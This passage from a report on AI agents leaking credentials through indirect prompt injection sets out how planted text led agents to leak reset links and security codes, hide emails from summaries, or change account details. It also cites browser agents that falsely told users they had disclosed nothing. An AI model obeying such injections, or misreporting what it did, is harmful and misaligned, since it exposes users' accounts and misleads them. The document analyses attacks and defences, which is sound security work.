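| Repeated request | 25.0% | 0% | 79.1% | 7.3% |
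| Detector | 43.8% | 0% | 47.9% | 1.5% |
| Tool filter | 50.0% | 3.1% | 83.3% | 1.0% |

Delimiters made almost no difference to the attacks. The detector stopped nearly all of them, but it also made the agent fail over a third of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that the agent completed fewer tasks with this detector, because it raised too many false alarms.

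The tool filter did best on the larger set. The researchers write that every defence reduced the work completed, but in their figures the agent with the tool filter completed slightly more than the undefended one. The filter applies least privilege to each task, so an agent that keeps only the tool for reading a balance cannot send anything out. The filter cannot help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues found in 17% of AgentDojo's tests. It can also fail when the choice of the next tool depends on an earlier result.

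The results for the smaller set are less reliable, especially for the repeated-request defence. With that defence, the agent completed four of the 16 original tasks (25%). On the larger set, which includes those 16, it completed 38 of 48 (79.1%), so it must have completed at least six of the original tasks this time, even if it completed all 32 new ones. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that GPT-4o with the same defence completed 81% of AgentDojo's banking tasks while under attack.

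So the 25% probably came from a fault in one set of runs. The 0% attack success rate from those runs is also doubtful, because an agent that fails at most of its tasks may fail before it can follow the planted text. On the larger set, where the agent worked normally, 7.3% of attacks succeeded.

The success rates without a defence vary too. GPT-4o's 7.8% is five successful attacks out of 64. In a separate comparison of attack wordings, on GPT-4o and the same 64 tests, an attack that used the correct names of the customer and the model succeeded 16.8% of the time. Small differences between the defences are therefore weak evidence that one works better than another.

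All of these attacks used fixed wording. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that repeating the user's request would stop an attacker who knew about it, since the attacker could plant an instruction to ignore whatever came next. The 2025 team left CaMeL, a defence that controls where data can go, for future work.

### Whether safety training makes models wary of passwords

The researchers suggest that models withhold passwords because of their safety training. This reasonable guess fits Debenedetti and colleagues' earlier finding that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was as sensitive as emailing an authentication code. But the banking experiment measured only the models' behavior. Testing the cause would require comparing a model before and after safety training, or giving the same secret different names.

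Later studies have compared how newer models handle various types of data, though under different conditions. In *VisualLeakBench*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed four models 500 images of sticky notes with invented personal data. In the accompanying message, the user claimed the note was their own and asked for help reading the handwriting. The table gives the share of notes each model read out in full.

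| Data on the note | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 100% | 94.4% | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| Phone number | 85.7% | 87.3% | 73.0% | 23.8% |
| PIN | 29.8% | 82.5% | 63.2% | 77.2% |
| Password | 5.3% | 65.3% | 62.7% | 0% |
| API key | 0% | 54.0% | 55.6% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 behaved much as the banking experiment would suggest, but Claude and Gemini read out most of the passwords. In 89% of its disclosures, Claude gave the data in full and then added a privacy warning, which would come too late if an agent had already sent the data to an attacker.

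Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for some models' caution. Training may have taught them to withhold text in certain formats, such as the long random string of an API key, without giving them any general idea of privacy. The results fit both explanations. The test also involved no injection, and reading a note to someone who says they wrote it is often right. The results show how readily a model discloses each kind of data, which is only one factor in whether an attack succeeds.

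That reluctance can disappear when a request for a password looks routine. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to sign in to fictional services through links that led to deceptive pages. The models gave away account data in between 19.9% of tests (Claude Sonnet 5) and 76.7% (a small Llama model). Agents that submitted the login also filled in the identity and financial details requested on the next page.

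Some of these failures are more serious than others. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked data in 90.6% of cases where the page had the correct host name but lacked encryption, and in 9.4% of cases where the name was misspelled. Overall, though, the results suggest that a model's caution depends on the situation as well as the data. People normally enter passwords on sign-in pages, so an agent has little reason to hesitate there. The OpenClaw agent in Varonis's test likewise sent database passwords to "Dan" because doing so looked like part of its job.

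The agents leaked less when they were only sorting an inbox and had no instruction to sign in. Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, but largely because, as with the bank's detector, less legitimate work got done. It left 88.3% of the genuine account requests undone.

Agents can also reveal personal facts without sending them, because a website may be able to infer them from the agent's actions. *AgentTell* (2026) measured this kind of leak in browser agents. Facts such as the user's occupation, subscription tier and authentication settings leaked the most, and the names of services where the user had accounts leaked the least. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal.

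### Reset links and codes without a label

The banking experiment did not include a password-reset link. If a model's caution depends on seeing the word "password", the model would probably protect such a link poorly. This is an inference, since none of these experiments gave a model the same credential with and without a label.

The main reason is that an attacker doesn't have to name the credential. The planted text could ask for the latest message from a shop, and the link would come with it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a similar case from a two-week exercise in which 20 researchers tried to break a group of agents. An agent managing a mailbox refused an outsider's direct request for the Social Security number in an email. When the outsider asked for the whole email, the agent handed it over unredacted, including the Social Security number, bank account details and medical information.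 This was a single case, and the outsider asked openly instead of hiding an instruction, but the agent's caution depended on how the request was worded.

In SearchLeak, too, Copilot leaked a security code just by copying a subject line. Such a code also has no distinctive format and looks much like a PIN. In the sticky-note test, Grok-4 revealed 77.2% of the PINs but none of the passwords.

However, reset emails usually mention a password, which might make a model more careful. Attacks in AgentDojo rarely stole the authentication code in 2024, even though it was not a password, so a model's caution can extend beyond the word "password". But the attacker's instruction in that test openly asked for a security code.

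Labeling sensitive data would not reliably solve the problem either. In 44 of the 1,182 cases in *PrivacyPeek* (2026), the sensitive text was explicitly marked as confidential. Only three of the agents tested disclosed less in those cases. GPT-5.1 retrieved marked text about as often as unmarked text but then withheld it. The other two, both small Llama models, retrieved less of it. The sample is small, but it suggests that such markers have little effect on many models.

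*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a definition of a leak that does not depend on labels. In its example, Alice allows her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an injection makes the agent send the calendar, that does not count as a leak, because a genuine request would have had the same result. Including a reset code would be a leak, even if the code were an unlabelled string of digits, because no meeting request would have led the agent to send one.

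## How often attacks succeed, and how often they are found in use

The banking experiment used a few fixed texts, but a real attacker can rewrite a text that fails and try again. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public competition in which participants could do this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

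### A competition with 464 attackers

The competition lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the UK's AI Security Institute helped design it. Anthropic proposed the event and its models did best, but participants saw the models only under random names.

In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as email or a shop's ordering system. In 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The participant wrote the text that the agent would find in an email, file or web page. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and text inside a marketing email had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

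An attack usually counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's reply kept the user from noticing. Nine scenarios used only one of these checks.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Across all models, 4.8% of attempts succeeded against agents with tools, 3.1% against agents operating a screen, and 2.5% against coding agents. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

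Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind because conditions favoured the attacker. Participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked companies to turn off any filters around their models.

The published success rates may understate the risk of credential theft. An attempt usually counted as a failure if the agent carried out the harmful action and then told the user. But a thief may need only a minute to use a password-reset link, so telling the user afterwards does little good. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the check for concealment. The figures for Opus 4.5 imply that it carried out the action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate.

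The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could test a text privately before submitting it for judging. About 3% of all attempts succeeded, including the private tests, compared with 13% of submitted attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues break down the competition's results by type of agent, not by type of harm, so they give no separate success rate for data theft. Some participants tried to make agents forward mail or send out a financial statement, while others tried to make them open a garage door or post a bad review. Since the banking agents leaked some kinds of data far more readily than others, an overall rate of 0.5% or 8.5% is a poor guide to how often a model would leak a password.

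The organisers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model an assistant uses would therefore do well to develop the attack against the most resistant model available.

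### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose an attacker sends 100 emails, each with a 1% chance of success, and the result of one does not change the chances of the others. The probability that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even though the model resists 99% of attacks.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from another Gray Swan test, which used especially strong attacks. The table compares those results with the success rates we would expect if attempts were independent, calculated from the rate for a single attempt.

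| Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The prediction is close for ten attempts but much too high for 100, probably because some targets are harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, attacks might always succeed against one target in 100 and never against the other 99. The average success rate would still be 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target would have only a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, because repeating an attack doesn't help against a target on which it never works.

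Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure, as Radware did with Deep Research, can improve the odds from one attempt to the next. A text that has already worked is also much more likely to succeed than a new one. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. The formula is therefore a rough guide to how quickly risk can grow, and the true figure may be higher or lower.

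The number of attempts an attacker gets depends partly on the credential. A one-time code may expire after one or two attempts, but an old password stays in a mailbox for months, so the attacker can keep sending emails. Each email gives the owner or a spam filter another chance to notice the attack.

An attacker can also send the same text to many people. If it works on 0.5% of 10,000 assistants, the attacker can expect about 50 successes. This average holds even if the outcomes are correlated, but 0.5% may be too high for an attacker who can't see what each victim has asked their assistant to do.

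### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The results are hard to compare because the tests differ in the agent's task and the number of attempts.

Attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 differed widely between environments. According to VentureBeat, its system card from February 2026 reports no successes in 200 attempts against an agent in a restricted coding environment. Against an agent operating a screen, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one attack had succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the chance would have reached 78.6% after about eight tries, so they were again far from independent.

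Later models have done better in some tests. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% would be much more reassuring as the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked than as the share of single attempts that worked. Anthropic's card reports that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. It also describes the model's overall resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to its predecessors'.

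Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, which the user types, but 97.13% of indirect ones in OpenAI's tests. Indirect attacks, the kind that matters to an assistant reading mail, therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model.

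If 2.87% is the success rate for a single attempt, an attacker making independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 tries. According to a mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic reported results for up to 100 or 200 attempts, Google published no injection results for its Gemini models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 contained one score, for known attacks, with no results for repeated attempts. The Korean chatbot study showed that a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence about new ones.

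These figures do not cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which the two companies released in November 2026. A model's score also doesn't account for the ways data can leave the product built around it, so you can't tell from a system card alone how likely the product is to leak data.

PromptArmor claims that its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and the attacker's goals include data theft. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in the claim, but a single reproducible success would show that a model isn't immune.

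People who run their own agents may choose open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on one such model, Qwen3.5-27B, succeeded 34.6% of the time in difficult AgentDojo settings. Simple classifiers could usually detect an injection in a tool's output from such models' internal activity, even when the model went on to follow it. When the researchers used that signal to make the model reason about the danger before acting, the success rate fell to zero. This supports Edelman and colleagues' view that models often contain the information they need but fail to use it.

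### Injections found on the public web

The tests measure what happens when an assistant encounters an attack, but not how often that will occur. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched for injections that people had already placed on web pages. Their main source was Common Crawl, a public web archive. They processed 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the archive's October 2025 collection.

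The researchers searched this text for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about the subject, so two reviewers checked whether each match was addressed to an AI system, handling repeated cases in groups. Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 were genuine injections, found on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

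Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. These searches targeted injections, so the pages they added can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

Most of the injections had little to do with theft. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify automated visitors and 1,500 to influence a reputation. The most common template was a request for random numbers. Others were requests for a story, endless repetition of a fixed text, or an editorial on a chosen topic.

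None of the ten most common templates contains a request for a user's data. They account for 11,306 injections, or 73% of the total, so at most 27% could have been attempts to steal data. The true share is probably far smaller, because many of the remaining injections must also have been meant to protect content, detect bots or promote something. One common template contains an instruction to send the user to another website, which could be advertising or the start of a fraud.

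Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Only 220 came from visitors' comments and similar posts, the route used in the Reddit attack on Comet. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the injections succeeded at most 8% of the time when the model received a page as plain text, and around 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

The survey would have missed many of the attacks that worked on real products. Its search relied on stock phrases, but the emails used in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak read like ordinary office messages. Common Crawl also contains no private mailboxes, calendar invitations or shared company files, and an attacker who wants one person's reset link has no reason to publish the injection on a public page. The survey is good evidence that crude injections are rare on public pages and seldom target personal data, but it can't measure how often criminals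 send better ones by email.

### Evidence of criminal use

Security companies can see some of the traffic that a web survey misses. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) summarises a July report by one such company, Check Point. Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, and by May they made up nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed.

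That is a much higher rate than one page in 124,000, but the two figures measure different things. Check Point counted prompts that its detector flagged, and a flagged prompt may be a false alarm, a security test or a harmless injection like those the web survey found. Detections can also rise because the detector improves or new customers join. Even a genuine attack may have failed. The increase is a reason to expect more attempts, but it doesn't show how many thefts occurred.

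Check Point also describes attackers planting configuration files that agents load and trust across sessions. This resembles the malicious skill in PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork and the instructions planted in Copilot's memory, and suggests that criminals are interested in the same methods as researchers. Another of its examples is VoidLink, an 88,000-line program for controlling hacked computers, which one developer built with AI in under a week. VoidLink shows that AI can speed up writing criminal software, which is a separate problem from tricking someone else's assistant.

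The phishing emails Barracuda found are closer to the attacks on inbox assistants. They show that criminals have tried the technique on real mail, but not that an assistant revealed a password.

Neither this evidence nor the reports on Copilot, ChatGPT, Superhuman and Comet include a confirmed theft of a credential from a consumer assistant through indirect prompt injection. Those reports prove that such a theft was possible, because researchers carried out the attacks on working products, but they can't show how often it has happened.

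The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring, because attacks like ShadowLeak and SearchLeak give victims little to notice. Someone who discovers that a stranger has logged in to their account will usually suspect a reused password or a fake login page. Investigators would need records of what the model read and which web addresses it requested to confirm that an assistant had leaked the credential.

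## Letting an agent sign in without seeing the password: 1Password for Claude

Even the most resistant models in these tests followed some planted instructions, so a cautious designer assumes the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. One way to limit the damage is to keep credentials out of the model's context, because a model cannot leak text it has never received.

When an agent reaches a login page, users can give it the password or stop and do the task themselves, according to Cohen and Culea (2026) in *1Password for Claude*. Their post, from 16 July 2026, introduced a third option, in which 1Password fills in the login while Anthropic's Claude has stopped reading the page. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes the feature as a beta for paying customers who use Claude's desktop app on a Mac, with the Chrome extension that lets Claude operate the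 browser. It is off by default for Team and Enterprise plans.

### A sign-in, step by step

Suppose Maria asks Claude to reorder coffee from a shop where she has an account. Before the first sign-in, she has to pair Claude with 1Password. 1Password uses the Mac's code-signing checks to confirm that the app is really Anthropic's, and Maria confirms which 1Password account it may send requests to. 1Password remembers the pairing, but this alone doesn't give Claude any logins.

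Each new session of the agent also gets its own cryptographic keys. The agent must prove that it holds those keys with every request, so another browser extension cannot pose as Claude, and one session cannot use a login that Maria approved for another.

When Claude reaches the shop's login page, it sends 1Password a request to sign in there, sometimes with a short reason. 1Password uses the request only to find matching logins and treats everything in it as unverified. This is sensible because text planted on a web page could have influenced the request. 1Password also displays the request as plain text, so nothing in it can imitate 1Password's buttons.

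A window from 1Password's desktop app then shows Maria which login Claude has requested, and she can approve it, choose a different one or refuse. According to The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*, approval is biometric, so clicking a button on a web page isn't enough.

If Maria approves, the desktop app sends the login over an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension. The extension fills it in only if the page matches a website saved with that login, so it would fill in nothing on a fake shop with a misspelled address. The agents tested in *CredLeakBench* had to judge such pages themselves, and none did so reliably.

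The password must be in the page briefly so that the shop can receive it. During that time, Claude stops reading and tracking the page. The extension fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission went through. After a successful submission, the password has left the page by the time Claude looks again. If the submission fails, the extension clears every value it filled in before reporting the failure, so that Claude doesn't return to a page with the password still in the box.

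1Password's own code enforces the match between login and website, but the pause also requires Anthropic's software to stop reading when it should.

### What Claude sees and how long access lasts

Claude receives the title, username or email address, and saved websites of each approved item, which it needs to pick the right login. The only other information it receives is whether each step succeeded or failed. An injected instruction could make Claude leak an item's details, and a username can help someone write a convincing phishing email, but Claude cannot list the rest of the vault.

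The extension keeps approved logins encrypted in memory and never writes them to disk. It deletes them when Claude reports that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. Nine hours is much longer than ordering coffee takes, but the limit applies only to the logins Maria approved, whereas an unlocked vault gives access to all her logins.

1Password also removes its suggestions and notifications from any tab the agent controls. The company says this leaves the approval process as the agent's only way to use 1Password. If that also holds on 1Password's website, it would prevent the kind of vault takeover that Zenity Labs carried out in Comet. The account's history records every login released to an agent, which would help someone investigating a suspicious purchase.

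These are 1Password's descriptions of its own design. The company also promised that credentials would stay private in Comet, before Zenity Labs showed otherwise. But the new design relies on much more specific controls than that promise did, and outside researchers can test each of them.

### The risks that remain after sign-in

1Password lists four risks that it accepts. An attacker who can already run programs on the user's Mac may be able to interfere with the protections. The website receives the password, as it would if a person typed it, and a malicious script on the page may receive it too. A compromised Claude app could ask for logins the user doesn't need, though the user would have to approve each release.

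The fourth risk, that Claude can act inside the account once it has signed in, matters most for prompt injection. 1Password's guarantees cover storing, approving, delivering and filling in the login. What Claude does afterwards depends on Anthropic's safeguards.

In Maria's case, a product review on the shop's site might contain instructions for AI agents. If Claude followed them, it could send the coffee to another address or copy her order history into a public review. It might also change the email address on her account. The attacker could then have a password-reset link sent to the new address and set a new password without ever seeing the old one. Many sites, but not all, ask for the current password before changing the email address.

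The approval window offers limited protection against this. Maria would probably notice if Claude asked for her bank login while ordering coffee. But if planted text on the shop's site takes effect only after she has approved the shop's login, she will have seen nothing unusual in the window. Frequent requests could also lead users to approve them carelessly, a risk Zenity Labs warned about in Comet.

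In ITPro's *1Password teams up with Anthropic to give Claude access to your credentials*, Nancy Wang, 1Password's chief technology officer, describes the goal as letting an agent use a credential without seeing it. An attacker who steers the agent can use the account just as the agent can, for as long as the agent stays signed in. But the attacker doesn't get a password to try on other sites or use later, so the design removes much of the harm.

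### Proxies that hold API keys

API keys need a different arrangement, because programs send them with every request instead of typing them into a form once. Developers often keep keys in files that coding agents can read, and users sometimes paste them into a chat. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that once a key enters a conversation, the history keeps a copy, and so may logs, saved memories, error messages and any code the model writes. An attacker who obtains any copy can use the key elsewhere until its owner revokes it.

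Keys could plausibly leak through generated code. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* reports a count by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets. In 2025, 3.2% of public code changes written with Anthropic's Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all changes. The assistant may not have caused the difference, since its users may also work on projects that involve more keys.

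A credential proxy keeps the key away from the agent. The owner stores the key in a vault and records which service it is for. The agent writes a request without the key and names the connection it wants to use. The proxy, a trusted program outside the agent's control, checks the destination and adds the key only if the request is going to the right service, so it does not add the key to a request going to an attacker's server. The agent receives only the reply.

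The permission applies only to a particular use, as in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. The agent has only the name of the connection, which is useless outside the system, so it has nothing worth copying, unlike Copilot Cowork with its download links.

### The Corvic test

Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI, which sells such a vault, tested it on 27 September 2026. They ran two experiments in the closed environment where the product executes an agent's code, one connected to GitHub and the other to FRED, a service for economic data. They decided in advance what each of 16 probes should show, and all 16 results matched.

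In the most important probe, the code sent GitHub a request, without a key, for the account it was signed in to. GitHub returned an account, so the vault must have added a key. Other probes searched for the key in the program's settings and in common file locations, and found nothing. The researchers also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained a key. The successful GitHub request matters because it showed that the system was online, and a system with no internet connection would also have leaked nothing.

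The FRED connection failed because the vault placed the key in a request header. FRED requires the key in the web address, so it rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues reasonably scored security separately from whether the connections worked, so the security score was perfect even though one of the two connections failed.

Corvic was testing its own product on a small sample that it had chosen, and the paper calls the result a functional evaluation, not a certification. The researchers left out some obvious attacks, such as a service that redirects the request to another address or one that an attacker has taken over. They also ran fixed code instead of trying to mislead a model, so the test does not measure how often injections would succeed.

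Their replies from the three outside websites also show that code in this environment could contact servers unrelated to its connection. An injected agent could therefore use the GitHub connection to read private code and then send it to such a server, without handling the key. Kenney and colleagues recommend restricting which servers the code can contact as a separate measure.

They also judged how much the vault reduces eight threats. Five of their scores are:

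| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| A key leaks to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| An attacker reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connection has more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |

Each score is likelihood times impact, each rated from 1 to 5, so the maximum is 25. The ratings are the researchers' opinions about priority, so a fall from 25 to 12 does not mean injection became half as likely or half as harmful.

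The order of the results still shows where the vault helps most, which is against someone copying the key. It helps least when the key allows too much, because a GitHub key that can delete a project can still delete it when a proxy adds the key. Only narrower permissions at GitHub would change that. Injection falls in between, because an attacker can no longer steal the key but can still choose what the agent does with it.

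### CapSeal: limiting the request as well as the destination

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a stricter proxy, called a broker. Corvic's vault ties a key to a service, while CapSeal's broker can also limit what the agent asks that service to do.

The agent first requests permission for a particular kind of action. If the broker's policy allows it, the agent receives a handle, a reference that works only in the current session and expires. The policy can also require a person's approval. For a web request, the broker checks the method (for instance, whether the request reads or sends data), the server, the path on that server and the structure of the data. If any check fails, the broker rejects the request before using the key. It also removes credentials from the reply, in case the service repeats one back. Each request includes a number and a time, so an attacker cannot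 record a valid request and send it again.

CapSeal is even stricter with SSH keys, which are used for remote logins. The broker runs each command itself, and only if the command fits an approved template. It also checks the server's identity against a stored key, so an impostor at the same address would fail.

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent direct access to its secrets. They used scripted scenarios with fixed prompts, some of which were designed to make the agent reveal a key.

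| Measure | Two systems with direct access | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| API key leaked | 100% of trials | 0% |
| SSH key leaked | 0% | 0% |
| Key used outside its permitted purpose | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate requests completed | 100% | 100% |

The first row is strong evidence for the narrow claim that an agent holding an API key can reveal it on request, and that withholding the key prevents this. The middle rows are much less informative. Nobody in the test managed to misuse a key even on the systems without the restrictions that distinguish CapSeal from a simpler proxy, so the result cannot show that those restrictions prevent misuse.

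CapSeal's checks added a median of about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 to an SSH command, too little to notice while waiting for a language model. Setup is harder, because somebody has to decide which requests each task needs. If a rule permits free text in a field, that field can still carry private data. CapSeal also assumes that the attacker does not have full control of the computer it runs on.

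### Prompts stolen from AI suppliers without an injection

Keeping secrets out of prompts also helps when a model resists every injection. An assistant usually sends its context to a company's servers, where the model runs. Anyone who breaks into those servers can read a password in the context without tricking the model.

In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026), chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, tested how often this happens. His team baited about two million prompts with canary tokens, which alert their owner when somebody uses them. They found breaches at three AI providers, other cases of prompt theft, and providers that ignored customers' requests not to keep their data.

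*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers sent prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. If somebody tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt it had come from.

In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours and attempted to add their own users to the accounts. None of the three providers knew of the breach until Dragos told them. The stolen keys opened only empty accounts, but the same providers were handling real customers' requests, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

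The "zero data retention" setting that many providers offer would not have prevented this. It is a promise not to store prompts routinely after answering them, but an attacker inside the system can copy a prompt while the provider is processing it. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary on the news site anoni.net, reports that some requests stolen in the other two breaches used this setting.

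Some of the leaks did not require a break-in. The same summary describes a market where resellers compete to handle requests at the lowest price and can read and keep customers' prompts by turning on a request log. Some sellers tried to log in to Dragos's test servers with what they found. Systems at a Chinese AI lab extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, has acknowledged that its security monitoring saved addresses from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them. It has turned this off on the routes it identified and found no other disclosure of prompts to outsiders.

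Opening an address can be harmful when the address is a credential. If a prompt contained a pre-authorised download link, a system that opened the link would receive the file. If the prompt contained a reset link, anyone who could read the saved addresses might use it while it remained valid.

OpenRouter, a large intermediary that passes customers' requests to many companies that run models, describes its response in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The company removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 of the model services it lists, some only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company plans to run similar tests regularly, which seems wise because customers cannot check a retention promise themselves.

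The study shows that criminals look for credentials in prompts and try them quickly. It does not measure the risk for an ordinary user of Claude or ChatGPT, because Dragos did not name the three breached providers and the number of stolen canaries depends on where the team sent its prompts. A password that 1Password fills in never passes through Anthropic's servers, so a breach of those servers could not expose it in this way.

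### Which credentials these designs protect

| Credential | What can keep it from the model | What an attacker may still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Password | 1Password fills it in | Copies in old emails, notes and chats |
| One-time code | 1Password fills it in, if 1Password generates the code | Codes that arrive by email |
| Reset link | Neither design | The link, if the agent can read the mailbox |
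| API key | A proxy adds it | Copies in files, and any action the key permits |
| Session cookie | The browser already attaches it | The account, through the agent |
| Access token | A proxy or the connector's server adds it | Any data or action within its scope |
| Pre-authorised download link | Neither design | The file, if the agent can read or create the link |

Both designs work for credentials that the agent needs to use but not read. They don't help with a reset link in an email or a security code in a subject line, like the one Varonis extracted with SearchLeak, because an assistant that summarizes mail has to read the emails.

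This gap also weakens the protection for passwords. 1Password for Claude uses the same Chrome extension that Zenity hijacked to take over accounts through password resets. 1Password would keep the old password secret, but Claude could still read the reset link in the inbox that lets an attacker replace it.

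## Giving an assistant only the data a task needs

Credential vaults don't protect a password reset link in a mailbox that the assistant can read. Most tasks, however, need very little mail. Ordering coffee needs none, and summarizing the day's messages doesn't require last year's. Least privilege would mean choosing the data separately for each task, before the model reads anything an attacker might have written.

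### AirGapAgent: one model selects and another talks

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early design of this kind. Its agent deals with an outside party for the user, such as when booking a restaurant table. The outside party may be an attacker who asks for more data than the booking requires. One language model, the minimiser, sees the user's request and all of the user's data, and selects the data the request needs. A second model then talks to the outside party with only that selection in its context.

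Nothing the outside party writes reaches the minimiser, so an attacker who completely deceives the second model can get only the data the minimiser selected. If the outside party has a good reason to want other data, the agent has to ask the user.

The design uses contextual integrity to decide what data a task needs. This is Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flowing as people expect in a given setting. A flow has a sender, a recipient, a person the information is about, a type of information and conditions for sharing it. Changing any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. In an example from *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a postal address is appropriate for arranging a delivery but not in a request for product support. A shop emails Maria a reset link on the understanding that only she will use it, and her permission for an assistant to read her mail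 does not change that.

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design on 20 invented people, each with 26 facts such as a name, medications and a Social Security number. Gemini Ultra labelled which facts each of eight tasks needed, and the researchers checked the labels. The outside party then asked for one fact at a time, either plainly or with a made-up story that seemed to justify the request. The table gives results for the easier part of the test, using 2024 models.

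| Model | Unneeded facts withheld under attack, ordinary agent | Unneeded facts withheld under attack, AirGapAgent | Needed facts shared without an attack, ordinary agent | Needed facts shared without an attack, AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

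Without an attack, the ordinary Gemini Ultra agent withheld 94.4% of the unneeded facts. The made-up stories cut that protection by about half. AirGapAgent's protection hardly changed, but its minimiser sometimes left out facts the task needed.

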